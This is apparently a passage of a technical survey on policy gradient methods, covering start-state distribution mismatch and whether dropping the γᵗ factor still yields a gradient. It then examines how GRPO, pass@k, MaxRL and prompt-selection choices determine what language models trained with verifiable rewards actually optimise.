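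*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) shows how bad this can get in a chain of n states with the goal at the right-hand end. In every state, two actions move the agent left and one moves it right. An agent that chooses at random takes 3 steps on average to get from the first state to the second. Reaching each later state takes twice as long as reaching the one before, plus 3 steps, so the next three take 9, 21 and 45 steps. The whole trip takes 3(2ⁿ − n − 1) steps on average, or about 3 × 10¹⁵ for n = 50.

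Until the agent reaches the goal, every return it observes is zero, and so is any sensible estimate of the gradient. An estimate of zero is nearly correct in size, since the true gradient is tiny, but it gives no direction for changing the policy.

Knowing the gradient exactly would not help much either. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) studies a chain with H + 2 states, four actions and γ = H/(H+1). If the probability of the correct action is below 1/4 in every state, then for large H the gradient's norm is at most (1/3)^(H/4). For H = 600 this bound is less than 10⁻⁷¹, even though the expected return is at least 75 below the best possible. Many of the higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use curvature to escape flat regions don't solve the problem.

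Learning can also make an agent visit a state less often. Kakade and Langford simulated a problem with two states, i and j, in which the agent learned to stay in i and so had less and less opportunity to learn in j. The share of time it spent in j fell from 0.2 to as little as 10⁻⁷, and its average reward stopped improving for a long time.

### Training from other start states

Kakade and Langford's remedy is to start training episodes from a distribution ρ_train that is broader than ρ. The training objective J_train is then the average of V(s) over ρ_train. If the agent may use any policy, a uniformly optimal policy maximises both J and J_train, so the broader distribution can speed up learning without changing what the agent should learn.

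How much it helps depends on whether ρ_train covers the states that an optimal policy visits. Agarwal and colleagues measure this with the distribution mismatch coefficient,

C = maxₛ d\*(s)/ρ_train(s)

where d\* is the normalised discounted state distribution of an optimal policy that starts from ρ. States where no decision matters, such as the ended state, can be left out. The coefficient comes from the following argument, in which A is the advantage under the current policy π.

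1. By the performance difference lemma, J(π\*) − J(π) is at most Σₛ μ\*(s) maxₐ A(s,a), where μ\*(s) is the optimal policy's discounted number of visits to s.
2. Let m(s) be the current policy's discounted visits to s in training. Multiplying and dividing each term by m(s) shows that the sum is at most maxₛ [μ\*(s)/m(s)] × Σₛ m(s) maxₐ A(s,a).
3. The second factor is a slope. It is the rate at which J_train rises when the policy starts to shift towards the best-looking action in every state.
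4. The visit at step 0 alone contributes ρ_train(s) to m(s), so m(s) is at least ρ_train(s). Since μ\* = d\*/(1−γ), the first factor is at most C/(1−γ).

The result is

J(π\*) − J(π) ≤ C/(1−γ) × (slope of J_train towards the best-looking actions)

If C is finite, a policy where this slope is nearly zero must be nearly optimal. This property, called gradient domination, rules out suboptimal local maxima even though J is not concave in the policy.

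In the two-state example, the real task starts in X or Y with equal probability. C/(1−γ) is 1.9 if training uses the same start probabilities, 500 if only one training episode in 1,000 begins in X, and infinite if every training episode begins in Y. In the last case, the bound gives no guarantee, and the training objective has no upward slope at the policy (stop, stop), although that policy's J on the real task is 0.4 below the maximum.

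*On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that C is at most n if training episodes start uniformly at random over n states. In Kakade and Langford's chain with 50 states, uniform starts would reduce C from infinity to at most 50. Some episodes would begin next to the goal, so the agent could learn the correct action there first and work backwards.

Agarwal and colleagues turn the inequality into a bound on the number of gradient steps, which grows with C² and with 1/(1−γ)⁶. At γ = 0.99 the second factor alone is 10¹², so the bound is useful for showing what learning time depends on, but not for predicting it. They also prove that the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update, gets within ε of the best return in at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) steps for any start distribution. For a tabular softmax policy, the rescaling cancels the factor μ(s). But this result assumes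 exact gradients. An agent that has to estimate action values still needs data from the relevant states, and if its model of those values is imperfect, the bound again includes C, which multiplies the model's error.

Training from a broader distribution of start states has two practical limits. The designer must be able to place the agent in the chosen states, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere. Also, if the policy class is restricted, the best policy for ρ_train may do badly under ρ. Kakade and Langford suggest giving ρ some weight in the training distribution, but they do not prove that this works.

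### Leaving out γᵗ

In the exact gradient, the contribution from step t has a factor of γᵗ, so the agent learns very little from the later part of a long episode. Most implementations store the steps of recent trajectories together, draw from them at random and give them all equal weight. They still use γ to compute Q, so the expected update is

F = E[Σₜ Q(sₜ,aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

This discount-dropped update weights each state by its undiscounted number of visits but still discounts rewards when valuing actions. In the two-state example, it changes the weight on Y from 0.5 + 0.45p to 0.5 + 0.5p, which makes hardly any difference.

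Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, which they revised in October 2026, ask whether F is the gradient of some other objective. They first rewrite it as a sum of value gradients:

F = Σₛ w(s) ∇V(s), with w(s) = ρ(s) + (1−γ) Σₜ₌₁ P(sₜ = s)

where the sum over t runs from 1 to the end of the episode. The start state has a weight of 1, and each later state has a weight of 1−γ. To see why, consider the action at step i. It affects the value of the state at step i and of every earlier state, discounted by the number of steps in between. Its total weight is therefore

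γⁱ + (1−γ)(γⁱ⁻¹ + … + γ + 1) = γⁱ + (1 − γⁱ) = 1

so every action has equal weight, as in F.

If the weights w(s) were fixed, F would be the gradient of Σₛ w(s)V(s). But w(s) changes with the policy, and F leaves out the effect of that change.

Nota and Thomas show that this matters with a two-parameter problem. It changes the X and Y problem so that every episode begins in X, stopping in X earns no reward, and stopping in Y earns a reward of 1. The agent goes from X to Y with probability p and stops in Y with probability q, so its expected discounted return is γpq. The slopes are as follows.

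| | With respect to p | With respect to q |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted return, γpq | γq | γp |
| Undiscounted return, pq | q | p |
| Discount-dropped update, F | γq | p |

F combines one slope from each objective. In a gradient, the slope for p must change with q at the same rate as the slope for q changes with p. For F these rates are γ and 1, so F is not a gradient for any γ below 1.

We can also see the inconsistency by following a closed loop. If F were the gradient of some function, the changes in that function around the loop would cancel. Starting from p = q = 0, raising p to 1 changes nothing because q is 0. Raising q to 1 then adds 1. Lowering p back to 0 subtracts γ, and lowering q to 0 changes nothing. The total is 1 − γ instead of zero, so F is not the gradient of any function.

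### An update that finds the worst policy

In the two-parameter problem, F is harmless because it always raises both p and q. Nota and Thomas give a different example, in which F leads to the worst possible policy. The agent chooses twice between actions 1 and 2, and must use the same probability p of action 1 both times.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first choice | +1 | −1 |
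| Reward for the second choice | −2 | +2 |
| Final reward, set by the second choice | +100 | −100 |

Always choosing action 1 gives a total of 99, and always choosing action 2 gives −99. If γ = 0, only the first reward counts in J, and action 1 is still better, with a return of 1 instead of −1.

Let p depend on a single softmax parameter. With γ = 0, each action value is the immediate reward. The first choice contributes 2p(1−p) to F, and the second contributes −4p(1−p). Their sum is −2p(1−p), which is negative for every p between 0 and 1. The agent therefore chooses action 2 more and more often, and its expected return approaches −1 with discounting and −99 without, the lowest values any policy can have. The exact gradient of J weights the second choice by γ = 0, so only the term 2p(1−p) remains, and following the gradient leads the agent to action 1.

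A discount factor of zero is extreme, but Nota and Thomas point out that similar examples exist for γ of 0.99 or higher when episodes are long. Suppose the second choice comes 100 steps after the first and the final reward comes another 500 steps later. At γ = 0.99, always choosing action 1 has a discounted return of about 0.51, and always choosing action 2 has −0.51. The first choice still contributes 2p(1−p) to F. At the second choice, the final reward has a weight of only 0.0066, so that choice contributes about −2.7p(1−p). The sum is negative again, so the agent learns to choose action 2.

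Nota and Thomas distinguish this failure from ordinary short-sightedness. They also describe a task where the update that drops the discount reaches the policy with the highest discounted return, but that policy has the lowest undiscounted return. A designer can attribute that result to the choice of γ. In the example with two choices, the update lowers both the discounted and the undiscounted return.

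### What the papers behind popular algorithms claim

Nota and Thomas also reviewed the eight papers behind the policy gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular code library. The algorithms include A3C, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC). All eight leave out explicit weighting by γᵗ when they update the policy, but only one of the papers points this out.

The A3C paper wrongly describes an update without the factor as an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected discounted return, and the paper on ACKTR, a variant of A3C, makes a similar mistake. The SAC paper acknowledges that such updates do not optimise the discounted objective, but says they optimise the average reward instead. It cites a 2014 analysis by Thomas, which shows this only for certain natural-gradient methods in continuing tasks, under an additional condition. Nota and Thomas consider the claims in three more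 papers misleading.

These mistakes are in the stated theory and do not show that the algorithms fail. The proof about F does not cover every complete algorithm either. PPO, for example, collects a batch of data and then improves a separate objective, defined on that batch, that does have a gradient. SAC draws states from a store of old experience, so its state weights also depend on earlier policies. *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) shows that ignoring this kind of mismatch can also lead to poor policies.

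### When the discount-dropped update still finds the best policy

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, give several reasons why the update so often works. In a version from October 2026, they prove that it reaches the highest possible J if the policy is a table and ρ gives every nonterminal state a positive probability. They assume that the expected updates are exact and that every policy eventually ends the episode in episodic tasks and keeps returning to all states in continuing tasks.

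With a table, the agent can improve its choice of action in each state separately, so a state's weight affects how quickly the agent learns there but not which action is best. The weights only need to stay above some positive minimum, which coverage by ρ guarantees.

For tabular softmax policies, Wang and colleagues also work out which update is faster in the long run. If every state has a single best action, the remaining error in J eventually shrinks like a constant divided by the number of updates. With the same step size and with both sets of state weights normalised, the ratio of the errors tends to

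(error without γᵗ) / (error with γᵗ) → (1/n) Σₛ d_disc(s)/d_undisc(s)

d_disc and d_undisc are the optimal policy's discounted and undiscounted state distributions over the n nonterminal states. In the two-state example with equal start probabilities, d_disc is 0.345 for X and 0.655 for Y, while d_undisc is 1/3 and 2/3. The ratio is 1.009, so leaving out γᵗ makes the final error about 1% larger.

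The ratio is below 1 when the states that the optimal policy rarely visits tend to come late in an episode. Leaving out γᵗ then gives more weight to the states where learning is slowest. If the rare states come early, leaving it out takes weight away from them and slows learning. Wang and colleagues checked the formula in two small environments, choosing start distributions so that each update should do better in one case and worse in the other. The error ratios approached the predicted values.

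These guarantees no longer hold for neural networks and other policies that share parameters between states. For these policies, Wang and colleagues prove that the difference between the two normalised update directions is at most a constant times 1−γ. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts this bound to about a tenth. For episodic tasks, however, the constant grows with the square of an upper limit on the expected episode length. If that limit is 1,000 steps, its square times 1−γ is 10,000 at γ = 0.99, so the bound does not rule out a failure like the one with two choices.

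They also trained small neural networks on three tasks. These were a continuing version of CliffWalking, where the agent has to avoid a cliff on a grid, the slippery grid FrozenLake, and Acrobot, where it has to swing up a jointed arm. They used 10 random seeds for each setting and compared ordinary training with a corrected version that weighted each step by γᵗ and normalised the weights. As γ approached 1, the two versions' learning curves and gradients generally became more similar. At lower values of γ, ordinary training could learn faster, even when measured by discounted return. In some CliffWalking settings, the corrected version improved faster at first.

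### Later steps as extra training data

In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) had already tested PPO on simulated robots, with 30 runs per setting. They tuned the learning rate separately for the versions with and without the γᵗ factor, which matters because multiplying by γᵗ also makes the updates smaller.

In their first set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the undiscounted return as the goal. The exact update for this goal has no factor γᵗ to leave out, but the critic should use γ = 1. They tried critic discounts of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1. The best discount was always below 1, and using 1 usually lowered performance.

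Part of the reason is noise, since an undiscounted return depends on random events much further ahead. But a discount below 1 still helped when Zhang and colleagues trained the critic on one-step targets, which are less noisy. They then gave the critic additional sampled transitions, which should reduce noise further, but with a critic discount of 1 this significantly lowered performance in four of six tasks. They conclude that values with a long horizon are also harder for a network to represent.

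In the second set, the goal was the discounted return, so the exact update includes γᵗ. Each of the 12 tasks combined a simulated robot with a value of γ. Ordinary PPO beat the corrected version in eight of them, although only the corrected version included γᵗ.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that later steps help the network learn useful features of the environment. To test this, they gave the network two outputs. One chose the agent's actions and learned with weights of γᵗ. The other learned with the remaining weights, 1 − γᵗ, and affected behaviour only through the layers the two outputs shared. This version beat the corrected PPO in all eight tasks where ordinary PPO had beaten it, and roughly matched ordinary PPO in five of them.

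They then made late steps misleading by flipping the sign of every reward once γᵗ fell below 0.05. At γ = 0.95 this happens after 59 steps of an episode that can last 1,000, so in most of the data the agent is rewarded for the opposite of what earns a high discounted return. The agent could observe the time step, so in principle it could have learned different behaviour for the two phases. Corrected PPO beat ordinary PPO by a large margin in 10 of the 12 tasks, and the version with two outputs performed about as well as corrected PPO.

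### What reconciles these results

The proof that F is not a gradient is consistent with the proof that it finds the best policy, because an update can reach a maximum without always taking the steepest path. When the policy is a table, with separate parameters for each state, any positive weights on the states lead to the same best policy. In Nota and Thomas's example, two choices share one parameter, so the agent has to trade one off against the other, and the weights determine the outcome. The discount-dropped update gives the second choice full weight, as if later rewards mattered, but leaves out the final reward that follows from it.

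With shared parameters, the danger depends on how γ compares with the delays in the task. Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, makes this precise by comparing F with the gradient of the undiscounted return, J₁. By the Bellman equation, the expected reward at step t is the expected value of V(sₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁). Adding these up over an episode leaves V(s₀) once and (1−γ)V(s) for every later state, which are exactly the weights w(s). Hence

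J₁ = Σₛ w(s) V(s)

for every γ. Under (go, stop) in the two-state example, w is 0.5 for X and 0.55 for Y, and 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.55 × 2 = 2, the undiscounted return from either start. Applying the product rule to the formula for J₁ gives

F = ∇J₁ − Σₛ V(s) ∇w(s)

The start probabilities in w(s) are fixed, so the error term has a factor of 1−γ. If γ is close enough to 1 for the task, F is nearly the gradient of the undiscounted return, which many researchers report anyway.

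In the example with two choices and γ = 0, the gradient of J₁ is 198p(1−p) and the error term is 200p(1−p), which leaves −2p(1−p). The error is large because choosing action 1 more often makes the state with the final reward of 100 more likely, and F omits this effect. Stretching the example to 600 steps produces almost the same error at γ = 0.99, because the small factor 1−γ applies to hundreds of states between the second choice and its reward, and their contributions add up.

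Nota proves that the error disappears in the limit if γ rises towards 1 during training, with 1−γ shrinking at least as fast as the step size. Under standard smoothness conditions, the gradient of J₁ then tends to zero. In a restricted policy class, the result may still be only a local optimum.

This explains why a high γ makes the update safer, but not why ordinary PPO can beat the exact update on the discounted return. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the exact update makes poor use of data because it gives almost no weight to most of a long episode, although the network can learn things from those steps that are useful at the beginning. Whether they help depends on how similar the later part of the task is to the earlier part. If the two differ, a designer who actually wants a high discounted return has good reason to restore γᵗ, or to use later steps only for training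 the shared layers.

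## What do language models trained by reinforcement learning maximise across prompts?

Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks such as maths and programming, where a program can check each answer. One network has to handle every prompt, so the weights on the prompts can affect the model that training produces, as in any restricted policy class. These weights come partly from ρ and partly from details of the algorithm that designers usually choose to reduce noise.

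### Prompts as start states

The prompt is the start state, and ρ gives the probability of drawing each prompt from the training set. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word, to the end, so the environment itself has no randomness. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual reward as 1 at the end of a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is usually 1.

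The value of a prompt x is then p(x), the probability that the model answers it correctly, and

J(π) = Σₓ ρ(x) p(x)

is the model's mean accuracy with one try per prompt. Since the state contains the whole prompt, two different prompts never lead to the same state. They affect each other only because they share the network's parameters.

The checker often looks only at the final answer, so p includes correct answers that the model reached by faulty reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, write

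p = cα + (1 − c)β

where c is the probability of sound reasoning, and α and β are the probabilities of a correct answer after sound and unsound reasoning. If c = 0.5, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, then p is 0.55, and 0.1 of that is luck. They prove that if α is larger than β, a common training method makes sound reasoning more likely on average. But a lucky answer earns the same reward as a well-reasoned one, so better guessing also raises J.

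### How the advantage determines the objective

Most of these training methods share a routine. They draw a prompt x, have the model answer it M times, give each answer yᵢ an advantage Zᵢ based on the rewards, and move the parameters in the direction

(1/M) Σᵢ Zᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ|x)

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that the choice of advantage also determines what the method maximises. With right-or-wrong rewards, several popular methods maximise

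J_h = Σₓ ρ(x) h(p(x))

for some increasing function h. The function follows from the advantage in four steps.

1. Let Zᵢ be b if answer i is correct and a if it is wrong. Both numbers may depend on how many of the other M − 1 answers are correct.
2. Hold that number fixed and average over the possible answers. Because π∇log π = ∇π, correct answers contribute b∇p and wrong ones contribute a∇(1 − p) = −a∇p. The total is (b − a)∇p.
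3. Average b − a over the number of correct answers among the others. This number has a binomial distribution that depends only on p, so the result is a function of p. Call it h′(p).
4. The expected update is h′(p)∇p, which is the gradient of h(p) by the chain rule.

Plain REINFORCE uses the reward itself as the advantage, so b is 1 and a is 0. Then h′(p) = 1 and h(p) = p, which gives the ordinary J. A variant called RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward. This lowers a and b by the same amount, so h does not change.

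Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, subtracts the whole group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a very large group, the average is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so b − a = 1/√(p(1 − p)) and h(p) = 2 arcsin(√p). The factor of 2 only changes the step size, so the table below omits it.

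Other methods maximise the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds, called pass@k. Here h(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and h′(p) = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. If a method instead averages ∇log π over only the correct answers, h is close to log p.

| Objective for each prompt | Weight h′ at p = 0.5 | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (REINFORCE) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| arcsin(√p) (GRPO, very large groups) | 1.0 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
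| GRPO with groups of 8, on the same scale | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Success in at least one of 8 tries | 0.06 | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| log p | 2 | 10 | 100 |

Only the ratios within a row matter. Under pass@8, a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time has about 120 times the weight of one it solves half the time. Under GRPO, the ratio is 5 with very large groups and only 1.4 with groups of 8. When the model rarely solves a prompt, most small groups contain no correct answer, and GRPO makes no update from them. So on hard prompts, GRPO with small groups is closer to maximising mean accuracy than the arcsine formula implies.

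A prompt with a high weight can still produce a small update, because the weight multiplies ∇p, which is small when success is rare. If a single softmax parameter controls whether the answer is right, the slope of p is p(1 − p). Multiplying this slope by the arcsine weight gives 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.05 at p = 0.01. GRPO thus gives hard prompts more weight than REINFORCE does but still learns fastest from prompts of medium difficulty.

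### When prompts compete

If the model can improve on each prompt without getting worse on another, a single policy can reach the highest possible p on every prompt. That policy also gives the highest h(p) on every prompt for any increasing h, so all increasing h share the same best policy. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to plain p, although they note that the choice may affect how training proceeds.

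The choice of h matters when improving on one prompt makes the model worse on another. Suppose a model cannot tell prompts A and B apart, so on either prompt it uses method 1 with probability q and method 2 otherwise. Method 1 always solves A and never B, while method 2 solves B half the time and never A. The success probabilities are therefore q for A and (1 − q)/2 for B. If both prompts are equally common, the objectives give the following results.

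| Objective | Best q | p for A | p for B | Mean accuracy | Mean pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| arcsin(√p) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| log p | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Pass@8 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.96 |

If the model could tell the prompts apart, it would use method 1 for A and method 2 for B under all four objectives.

Training a model to succeed within several tries can lower its accuracy on a single try. At q = 0.9, a small increase in q raises mean accuracy at a rate of 0.25 but lowers mean pass@8 at a rate of 1.4. The model already solves A in almost every set of eight tries, so changing q affects mean pass@8 mainly through B.

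In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found that training a language model to raise pass@k can lower its mean accuracy. On any one prompt, the gradient of pass@k is a positive multiple of the gradient of the success rate p, so the two objectives agree. They can disagree when averaged over prompts if updates that help the hard prompts hurt the others. To measure this, they take the dot product of each prompt's gradient of p with the gradient of mean accuracy. If the average of these products, weighted by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, is negative, a small step along the gradient of pass@k lowers mean accuracy.

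With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 550 problems from the MATH dataset, the average was positive with equal weights and negative with pass@k weights. The test left out problems of medium difficulty, which made a conflict easier to find. It also covered only the parameters of the last hidden layer.

Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to maximise pass@8 in five runs, each with 500 steps on 2,000 MATH problems. On 500 held-out problems, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, but accuracy on one try fell from 70.1% to 67.7%.

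A high pass@k can also overstate what a model understands. If a guess is right 2% of the time, 100 guesses will include at least one correct answer 87% of the time. Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, using another language model to judge the reasoning. When they required both sound reasoning and a correct answer, the trained model did better for every number of tries up to 1,024.

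### How much weight should hard prompts have?

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue for maximising log p, the usual objective in supervised learning. Its weight is the sum of a series:

1/p = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …

The kth term weights pass@k by 1/k. Maximising log p therefore combines the objectives for every number of tries, while ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term.

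Their algorithm, MaxRL, is a small change to REINFORCE. It divides the sum of the updates from correct answers by the number of correct answers instead of by the total number, N. The basic form of MaxRL keeps the first N terms of the series, so generating more answers per prompt changes the objective, whereas in REINFORCE it only reduces noise.

Tajwar and colleagues trained a small network on a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze did better than RLOO with 128. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 maths prompts, with 16 answers per prompt. On four maths benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on a single try and did better with many tries. When a perfect checker picked out correct answers, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as MaxRL to reach the same success rate.

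These results seem to conflict with the loss of single-try accuracy that Barakat and colleagues found. One likely reason is that log p never gives a prompt a weight below 1, so training still helps preserve performance on prompts the model already solves, whereas Pass@8 gives a prompt with p = 0.9 a weight of less than one in a million. Barakat and colleagues also started with a different model, which already solved 70% of the test problems.

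*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) compares GRPO with several methods that give hard prompts more weight, including one with the weight 1/p. The starting point mattered in these experiments. The Qwen2.5-3B base model began with an accuracy of about 2.5% on arithmetic puzzles, such as making 952 from six given numbers. GRPO levelled off at about 74%, while the best of the other methods reached about 80%. Many puzzles were still hard late in training, and GRPO made little use of them.

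The weights made no clear difference on models that could already reason fairly well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 38% to between 53% and 56% on MATH with every method. Few of the problems still had a low but nonzero success rate after 90 steps, so there were few problems for the extra weight to affect.

Heckel and colleagues also ask which weight raises p fastest. In their simplified model, p grows at a rate of p(1 − p)ω(p), where ω(p) is the weight, so the time needed is the integral of 1/[p(1 − p)ω(p)]. If the integral of ω is fixed, the weight that minimises the number of updates is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is GRPO's weight. If the aim is instead to minimise the number of generated answers, the best weight becomes 1/(p√(1 − p)), because correct answers are rare at low p and progress there requires more samples. For hard prompts, this is nearly the weight for maximising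 log p. The model treats each prompt separately, so it can't determine how to weight prompts that compete.

### Choosing prompts during training

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all answers are right or all are wrong, because every reward then equals the average. For a group of G answers, this happens with probability

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

If each answer to a prompt is independently correct with probability p, the probability that eight answers are all correct or all incorrect is 0.8% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.1 and 92% at p = 0.01. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had an untrained Qwen3-1.7B model answer each of 37,970 maths prompts eight times. The answers were all correct or all incorrect for 51.4% of the prompts.

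If p is exactly zero, no weighting can help, because every reward is zero and the gradient is therefore zero too. In practice, a softmax network gives every answer some probability, so a "never solved" prompt is one whose sampled answers were all wrong.

Heckel and colleagues get some information from these failures by making the wrong answers less likely. The average of ∇log π over wrong answers is −∇p/(1 − p), so moving away from them raises p on average. On the arithmetic puzzles, leaving out groups with no success made training less stable and lowered the final accuracy. On the school maths dataset GSM8K, however, their base model solved only 1.3% of problems at first, so groups with no success would have dominated the updates, and the researchers ignored them for the first 50 or 100 steps.

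Many developers instead choose prompts that are likely to produce a mix of right and wrong answers. If ρₜ(x) is the probability of drawing prompt x at step t, the expected update is

Σₓ ρₜ(x) h′(p(x)) ∇p(x)

Drawing a prompt twice as often has the same effect on this update as doubling its weight. The choice of prompts depends on p, which changes as the model learns, so ρₜ changes throughout training.

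Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompts Live on an Arc* that any selection rule based on p changes the objective. Generating groups of answers and then discarding those that are all right or all wrong does not change it, because the discarded groups would not have contributed to the update anyway. Only the size of the update changes. DAPO discards these groups and draws more prompts until the batch is full, but this uses compute to generate answers that are then thrown away.

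Koyluoglu's method avoids much of this computation by predicting which prompts will be useful. It sorts the prompts into nine bins by how many of eight answers the untrained model got right. During training, it favours the bins whose rewards currently vary the most, but sometimes tries the others in case they have become useful. After 250 steps, Qwen3-1.7B reached 42.9% on held-out maths problems, compared with 41.6% for uniform sampling and 37.5% before training. The two scores after training are averages of two runs at each method's best settings. DAPO needed 2.1 times as many generated answers to match the new method's accuracy.

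Even when ρ is uniform, some prompts can contribute to updates more often than others. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured? (2026)* tracked three groups of prompts over five GRPO runs. Prompts that earlier work had labelled unlearnable produced no update in 68% of their appearances, compared with 21% for easy prompts.

Some filters remove prompts that could still have contributed to training. *ReNCE (2026)* describes a method that trains only on prompts where at least half of the answers are wrong. This worked better than removing only the prompts whose answers all received the same reward. The method also permanently removes prompts that the model solves more than 80% of the time.

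Permanently removing a prompt can be risky when prompts compete. In the example with prompts A and B, suppose training has reached q = 0.9 and the developer removes A. Training on B alone then pushes q to 0, so the model no longer solves A and mean accuracy falls from 0.475 to 0.25. A temporary filter would return A to training once the model started failing on it.

Removing very hard prompts can help too. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs (2026)* reports that training on easy and medium prompts worked better than training on the full dataset. This is compatible with the benefits of giving rare successes a high weight, because a prompt with no successes in the sample gives little useful information, while an occasional correct answer shows the model what to do more often.

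### Discounting to shorten the reasoning

At γ = 1, a correct answer earns the same reward whether it takes 200 tokens or 2,000, although the longer one costs more to generate. Ayoub and colleagues use a discount factor below 1 to favour shorter reasoning. The objective has the same form as for any single reward at the end, with time counted in reasoning tokens, K:

J_γ = E[γᴷ × 1[correct]]

When γ is close to 1, this is approximately P(correct) × [1 − (1 − γ)L], where L is the average length of correct answers. Accuracy then matters most, and among equally accurate policies, those with shorter correct answers score higher. Wrong answers score zero whatever their length, so shortening them does not directly increase the objective.

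Blackwell's theorem concerns policies that are best in every state, but a network may not be able to represent such a policy. Ayoub and colleagues therefore compare policies by J_γ for a fixed distribution of prompts. They assume a finite class of policies and a limit on answer length. J_γ is then a polynomial in γ for each policy, so the set of best policies stays the same for all γ close enough to 1, as in Blackwell's theorem. These policies have the highest accuracy in the class and, among those with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers on average.

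A network can represent only finitely many deterministic policies within the length limit, but infinitely many random ones. The result therefore applies to models that always output their most probable token, and Ayoub and colleagues tested their models this way.

A more accurate policy that uses more tokens may have the higher J_γ only if γ is very close to 1. Suppose one policy is correct 95% of the time with 500 reasoning tokens, and another is correct 90% of the time with 200. The first policy has the higher J_γ only if γ³⁰⁰ is above 90/95, which means γ must be above about 0.9998.

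Discounting also changes how much each prompt counts. At γ = 0.9998, a correct answer is worth 0.96 after 200 reasoning tokens and 0.67 after 2,000. If improving on some prompts makes the network worse on others, those that require long reasoning count for less.

Ayoub and colleagues trained four models with GRPO. They discounted only the correctness reward, and based the discount only on the number of reasoning tokens. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 0.5 to 1 percentage points, because the model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from large numbers. They also penalised large changes from a recent copy of the model, because a model that shortens its answers too quickly can lose its ability to reason.

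The table gives single-try accuracy in per cent and average response length in tokens, first without discounting and then with it.

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Length | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 → 91.1 | 218 → 170 | −22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 → 64.6 | 491 → 385 | −22% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 → 81.1 | 125 → 109 | −13% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 → 24.8 | 328 → 258 | −22% |
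| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 → 59.5 | 737 → 582 | −21% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 → 10.7 | 891 → 700 | −22% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2 → 27.4 | 522 → 437 | −16% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1 → 34.8 | 798 → 684 | −14% |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 → 61.0 | 1,134 → 716 | −37% |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 → 19.3 | 1,264 → 800 | −37% |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5 → 29.9 | 554 → 318 | −43% |
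| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9 → 35.7 | 1,060 → 708 | −33% |

Responses became shorter in every case, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 points. Accuracy held steady partly because Ayoub and colleagues considered only values of γ that at least matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, then chose the one with the shortest responses. The large gains on AMC and AIME are less certain than the reductions in length, because these tests contain few problems.

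In a further experiment with Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K, a lower γ reliably shortened responses but could also reduce accuracy. This fits the theory, although GRPO does not follow the gradient of J_γ exactly. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct, four with 190 reasoning tokens and four with 210. At γ = 0.9998, their rewards differ by only 0.004. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the advantages 1 and −1, the same as for four correct and four wrong answers without discounting. GRPO can therefore favour brevity much more strongly than J_γ would on prompts the model always solves. If shorter reasoning starts to produce wrong answers, the advantages again depend mainly on correctness.
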